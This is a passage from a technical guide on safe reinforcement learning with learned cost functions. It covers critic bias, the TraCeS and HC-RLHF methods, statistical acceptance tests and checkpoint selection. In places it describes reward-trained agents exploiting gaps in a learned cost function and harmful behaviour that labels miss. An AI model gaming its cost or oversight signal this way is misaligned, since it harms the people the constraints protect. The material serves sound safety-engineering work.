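On Goal and Button, agents with the standard model ended almost exactly at the learned limit, but their true cost was 7 units too high on Goal and 11 on Button. These on-policy agents measured the learned cost on new episodes and used it to adjust the multiplier. The new episodes couldn't reveal the error because the same faulty model scored them.

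Accuracy didn't predict the outcome either. On Button, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model, but its policy exceeded the limit by 11 units while the dead-zone model's policy stayed within it. A model can classify most episodes correctly and still give poor cost estimates for the worst ones.

Optimization isn't responsible for all of this excess. Li, Ruan and Geng also applied the learned cost functions to a common sample of 5,000 episodes from the Goal task. The sample's true average cost was above the limit, but the standard model's estimate was below it. The model therefore underestimated cost even on a sample that its own agent hadn't selected, and a margin could cover that part of the excess if the engineer measured it beforehand. The paper normalized the costs in this comparison, so the results don't show how much of the 7 units came from selection.

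Learned costs can also be far too high. On Goal, RLSF's model estimated a cost of 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. The agent's return was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent trained on the true cost. Adding a back-off there would have made the agent even more overcautious.

When Li, Ruan and Geng trained their cost model only in advance, their agents ended at a cost of 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, about 2.6 units over each limit. Costs fell to 18.5 and 34.9 when they also labelled some episodes from the current policy during training. Only 2,000 of the 20,000 labelling queries came from this later stage. The new labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the later stage also recalibrated the dead zone, widening it if the labels showed more unsafe episodes than the model predicted. On Push, the improvement is also smaller than the variation between runs.

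In a small language model test in the same paper, the standard method and the new one received almost identical scores from a shared cost model, −2.97 and −3.03. When a separate language model judged the answers, their harmlessness win rates were 76.5% and 82.1%. A learned score may therefore stop reflecting differences that another judge can still detect. How far such results apply to robots depends on what stays fixed during training. A language model usually trains against a frozen reward or cost model, which resembles a robot training with a frozen cost function. A cost critic, however, keeps learning from the robot's recorded costs, so its errors may shrink.

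### Cost functions learned from accepted and rejected episodes

TraCeS needs neither a cost function nor a numerical limit. For each step, it estimates a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the predicted probability that the episode has stayed acceptable so far. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation. The agent treats $-\log\hat P_t$ as the cost of the step and must satisfy

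$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t-\log\hat P_t\Big]\le-\log q,$$

where $q$ is the required share of acceptable episodes, 0.9 in the main experiments.

The logarithm creates a hidden margin. For $q=0.9$, the limit is 0.105. The algorithm caps the cost of a single step at 7, which is what a step can cost if the model predicts with certainty that it breaks the constraint. If every bad episode contains one such step and good episodes cost nothing, only 1.5% of episodes can be bad, although the stated requirement allows 10%. But this margin grows with the violations that the model predicts. A harmful episode that the model gives a 99% chance of being acceptable costs only 0.01.

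Low and colleagues' argument that the constraint works therefore depends on the model being accurate on episodes from the current policy, which restates the condition at the start of this section. That accuracy becomes less certain each time the policy changes, so they retrain the model on newly labelled episodes throughout training.

The rule for choosing which episodes to label uses the standard deviation of the predicted cost divided by its mean. This favours episodes the model is unsure about, but it can miss confident mistakes. For a single step, the ratio depends only on the model's uncertainty setting, however wrong the prediction is. Labelling a few randomly chosen episodes as well would give every mistake some chance of being found.

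Even perfect labels may not identify the right cause of a rejection. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their step costs are surrogates that needn't match the true ones. For example, if the robot broke lamps only in episodes where it also hit hazards, a model could attribute every rejection to the hazards. An agent trained on that model would learn to avoid the hazards but might keep breaking lamps. New labels would correct the model once the agent broke lamps without hitting hazards.

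On the eight tasks in the main comparison, TraCeS kept the average true cost between 11 and 24 against a limit of 25. Agents trained with the simplest learned cost function exceeded the limit on five of those tasks. The amount of feedback doesn't explain the difference, because the simplest cost function used more labels on every task, including 6,000 labelled episodes on Hopper compared with about 3,000 for TraCeS. The averages don't show whether the agent met its requirement that 90% of episodes be acceptable. On Walker2d, where the average was 24.1, many episodes could have gone over 25.

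The model's predictions on Walker2d also varied most for episodes near the limit. Training for reward pushes the agent toward the limit, so it tends to end up where the predictions are least certain.

In most of these tests, a program that knew the true cost supplied the labels. Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a person, who labelled 100 episodes per training run according to whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. Agents trained with TraCeS had a higher share of acceptable episodes than agents trained with the two other learned cost functions. A fall is easy to see in a recording, but if an episode includes harm that the person can't see, the label will be wrong and the agent will learn that the harm is acceptable.

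## Testing the trained policy and correcting the margin

Once training has produced a policy, the engineer can test whether the margin was large enough.

### The acceptance test

1. Freeze the policy and the margin. Write down the number of test episodes, the pass rule and what will happen after a failure.
2. Run fresh episodes under deployment conditions, with the rule for choosing actions that the deployed agent will use.
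3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost or the violation rate, and compare it with the true budget, not the training limit.
4. Train with other seeds and test each resulting policy in the same way.
5. Score a random sample of episodes with a cost measure that training never used.

Suppose the robot, trained against a limit of 19.5, averages 22.5 units over 400 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 0.75, so the 95% upper bound on the mean is $22.5+1.645\times0.75=23.7$, and the policy passes against the true budget of 25. With 100 episodes, the bound would have been almost exactly 25.

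This bound assumes that the average of the test costs is roughly normal, which rare, very high-cost episodes can make untrue. If the robot gets stuck against a hazard once in 300 episodes and incurs 1,000 units, its expected cost is 25.8 instead of 22.5. Yet 26% of 400-episode tests would contain no such episode, and the policy would usually pass them. Hoeffding's inequality requires only a known range of costs, but for a range of 0 to 1,000, its allowance with 400 episodes is 61 units. Reducing the allowance to 2.5 units would take about 240,000 episodes.

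A separate limit on the rate of disastrous episodes is more practical. If none of 400 test episodes is a disaster, the true rate could still be 0.75%, which would add about 7 units of expected cost that the test missed. If none of 3,000 episodes is a disaster, the missed cost is at most about one unit.

Training with the other seeds tests the training recipe, which matters if the engineer plans to retrain later. Even if five runs out of five pass, up to 45% of future runs could still fail, at 95% confidence. Ten passes out of ten lower that figure to 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 passes without a failure. So each retrained policy needs its own test, even if all the earlier ones passed.

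For the independent measure, someone could watch recordings of 100 random episodes and count broken lamps. If there are none, at most about 3% of all episodes involve a broken lamp. The engineer can also inspect the episodes with the highest reward, where the agent is most likely to have exploited a gap in the cost function, but those shouldn't count toward the estimated rate. A second cost model trained on the same labels is a poor check because it may repeat the first one's mistakes. If the engineer later adds lamps to the cost function, the next test has to cover other kinds of harm.

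### Choosing among checkpoints

An engineer who tests many checkpoints and keeps one that passes can divide the permitted error among them, as when tuning the limit. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates and a joint level of 95%, each candidate needs a 99.75% bound. To certify a violation rate of 1% from clean episodes, $n$ must satisfy

$$0.99^{n}\le\frac{0.05}{20}=0.0025,$$

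which takes 597 episodes instead of 299.

| Candidates | Level of each bound | Clean episodes to certify 1% | Allowance for expected cost, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 597 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 757 | 3.29 |

The number of test episodes grows slowly, but good policies fail the longer test more often. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation, but only a 55% chance of completing 597.

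Ranking the checkpoints on one set of episodes and certifying only the winner on another usually takes fewer episodes than certifying them all. With 20 checkpoints, ranking each on 100 episodes and then certifying the winner with 299 clean ones takes 2,299 episodes, while certifying all 20 takes 11,940. However, if the winner fails, the engineer has no certified alternative.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a more general procedure. For each candidate, the engineer tests the hypothesis that its risk is too high and computes a p-value, the largest probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true. An algorithm then accepts a set of candidates while limiting the chance of even one false acceptance. With 500 episodes and no violations, the p-value for a 1% violation rate is 0.0066, which is low enough for a single candidate but not for one of 20 under a Bonferroni correction.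 Since the guarantee covers the whole accepted set, the engineer can deploy the accepted candidate with the highest reward without a further correction.

If the candidate policies have a natural order, the engineer does not need to divide the allowed error among them. Suppose five policies were trained with back-offs of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. The engineer fixes that order before testing, tests each policy at the ordinary 95% level, and stops at the first failure. The engineer can accept an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

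Retraining after a failure also adds a candidate. An engineer who doesn't know how many attempts will be needed can allow an error of 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous amount on each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, and the first three attempts need 368, 437 and 505 clean episodes.

### Validation with a tolerance

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, use such a procedure where the cost is computation rather than harm. Their language models select which parts of the earlier text to read at each layer, and repeating the selection at every layer takes a lot of computation. They train a small controller that decides how many layers repeat the selection during the next stretch of work. The budget is an expected cost of 0.50, where 1 is the cost of repeating the selection at every layer.

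The candidates are checkpoints saved at preset points in every training run, plus every fixed schedule. Each candidate gets an upper bound on cost and a lower bound on task success, so $M$ candidates need $2M$ bounds, each at level $1-\alpha/(2M)$. Wang and colleagues deploy the learned controller with the highest success bound among those whose cost bound is at most 0.53. If no controller qualifies, they deploy the best qualifying fixed schedule, and if no schedule qualifies, they declare the budget infeasible.

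The limit of 0.53 is the budget of 0.50 plus a tolerance of 0.03, whereas a back-off would set the limit below the budget. Exceeding a computation budget by 6% is a minor problem. For the robot, the same 6% tolerance would allow an expected cost of 26.5 against a budget of 25.

The main controller's cost had an upper bound of 0.473 in validation but was 0.524 on the final benchmark, a set of software repairs. The controller would have failed validation under a limit of 0.47, which is the budget minus the 0.03 margin. The bound covered sampling error among tasks like those in validation, but the benchmark's tasks came from other software projects. The cost of one fixed schedule also rose, from 0.485 in development to 0.502 on the benchmark, so the change in tasks explains part of the controller's increase. The controller's cost rose at least three times as much, perhaps because, unlike a fixed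 schedule, it reacts to events during a task.

The validation pool contained 5,700 tasks from only 17 project owners. Tasks from the same owner resemble each other, so Wang and colleagues computed the bounds by resampling owners, keeping each owner's tasks together, instead of resampling individual tasks. For the same reason, 1,000 robot episodes on ten floor plans provide much less information about new floor plans than 1,000 episodes on 1,000 plans.

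### High-confidence safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines a margin during training with a test afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, also learns a cost from comparisons of which response is more harmful.

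1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model to maximize reward while its average cost $\bar C$ plus a multiple of the standard deviation $s_C$ stays within a limit: $\bar C+K s_C\le\tau$.
3. Generate responses to the $n$ test prompts and compute the upper bound $\bar C+t_{1-\delta,n-1}\,s_C/\sqrt n$, where $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error.
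4. Return the model if the bound is at most $\tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The margin in training is $K s_C$, with

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n}$$

for a training batch of $B$ responses. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These widen the margin because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts. They set $\delta=0.1$ and $n=4{,}000$. If $B$ is the 128 responses that their four processors generate per step, $K$ is about 0.50, while the final test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. The training margin is then about 25 times the allowance in the test, almost entirely because the batches are small.

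The test guarantees at most a 10% chance that the method returns a model whose expected cost is above the limit. This holds regardless of how training went, because the test prompts weren't used in training. However, the guarantee covers only one test, so an engineer who adjusts the margin after a failure needs new test prompts. It also holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not be true when people rephrase their prompts to get harmful answers.

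In 30 runs with 1,000 training prompts each, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test, so this experiment doesn't show whether the test can catch an unsafe one. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the pessimistic term, exceeded the two strictest. They ran each method only once per limit.

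A more serious weakness is that training, the safety test and the evaluation on held-out prompts all used the same learned cost model, so its errors affect all three. The model's zero point is also arbitrary, because it learns only from differences between responses. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF includes training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so an average cost below zero doesn't establish that most responses are harmless.

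Chittepu and colleagues added an outside check by having a GPT model compare responses to 100 unseen prompts. For the Llama version, it rated HC-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29. If the two were equally harmless, a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time. A second model gave a similar result, 49 to 33. This is modest evidence that HC-RLHF is more harmless, but comparing two models can't establish that either is safe enough.

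"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but some model still has to answer the prompts. The engineer might go back to the pre-RLHF model, but the judge rated it less harmless than the HC-RLHF model on 85 of the 100 prompts, so a fallback needs its own acceptance test.

### Warning signs and responses

Many problems show up in the training log before the final test.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
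|---|---|---|
| Measured cost rises while estimated cost stays flat | The policy has moved toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates | Compare the critic with fresh episodes; collect data more often; update the multiplier from measured costs |
| Critic disagreement falls while bias persists | The critics share an error | Add a fixed offset based on measured error; train the critics on different samples of the data |
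| The multiplier grows without limit | The training limit is unattainable, the critic misses a cost, or training has stalled | Estimate the lowest attainable cost; reduce the margin if the limit lies below it; otherwise inspect the critic and the training |
| Measured cost stays far below the training limit | The critic overestimates cost, the multiplier is still high after earlier violations, or the agent avoids the task | Check the return and the critic's bias before reducing the margin |
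| Seeds end at widely different costs | The multiplier oscillates, costs are rare, or runs settle on different behaviour | Damp the multiplier; use larger batches; test every policy separately |
| The independent measure fails while the training cost passes | The cost function leaves out some harm | Change the cost function, retrain and repeat the test |

A multiplier can keep growing even when the budget is attainable, so its growth does not prove that the limit is too strict. When Wang and colleagues trained a controller for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, with their shorter context length, its cost stayed at 0.59. The multiplier had reached 0.53 by the end of training and was still rising, whereas in their runs with longer contexts it peaked near 0.12 and then fell. But a fixed schedule for the same Gemma model met the budget, with a cost bound of 0.412. Either training had stalled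 or the controller's own overhead was too large, and a stricter limit would have fixed neither problem.

### When to change something other than the margin

A larger margin works if true cost falls about as fast as the training limit. Suppose the true budget is 25, a robot trained against 20 ends at a true cost of 27, and the engineer retrains it against 17. If the true cost falls to 24, the error is still 7, but the robot is within budget. If it falls only to 26.4, the error has grown to 9.4. At that rate, the training limit would have to drop to 10 to bring the true cost down to 25. Correcting the critic is then the better option, because the robot would probably lose much of its reward under such a low limit.

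Variation between runs can hide this difference. With five runs at each limit and a standard deviation of 3.2 units between runs, the estimated fall in cost has a standard error of 2.0 units, and the two outcomes differ by only 2.4 units. Lowering the limit by 6 units instead of 3 would double the difference without extra training runs.

The engineer can sort the critic's errors by state to find out what else has to change. If the critic underestimates cost mainly in states that the stored data rarely cover, it needs more data from them. If it underestimates cost where data are plentiful, the fault is more likely in the critic or its training targets, and methods such as removing the lowest cost quantiles may help. For periods when critics are unreliable, Li and colleagues suggest adding reachability analysis, which identifies states that can still lead to a violation, or a learned model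 of the environment. These would let the agent limit its costs during exploration without depending on the critic alone.

If the critic matches the recorded costs everywhere but the independent measure still shows harm, the engineer has to change the cost function. The old margin doesn't carry over to the new cost function, because the agent will learn different behaviour and the critic will make different errors. They also have to run new pilots before setting $b$ again.
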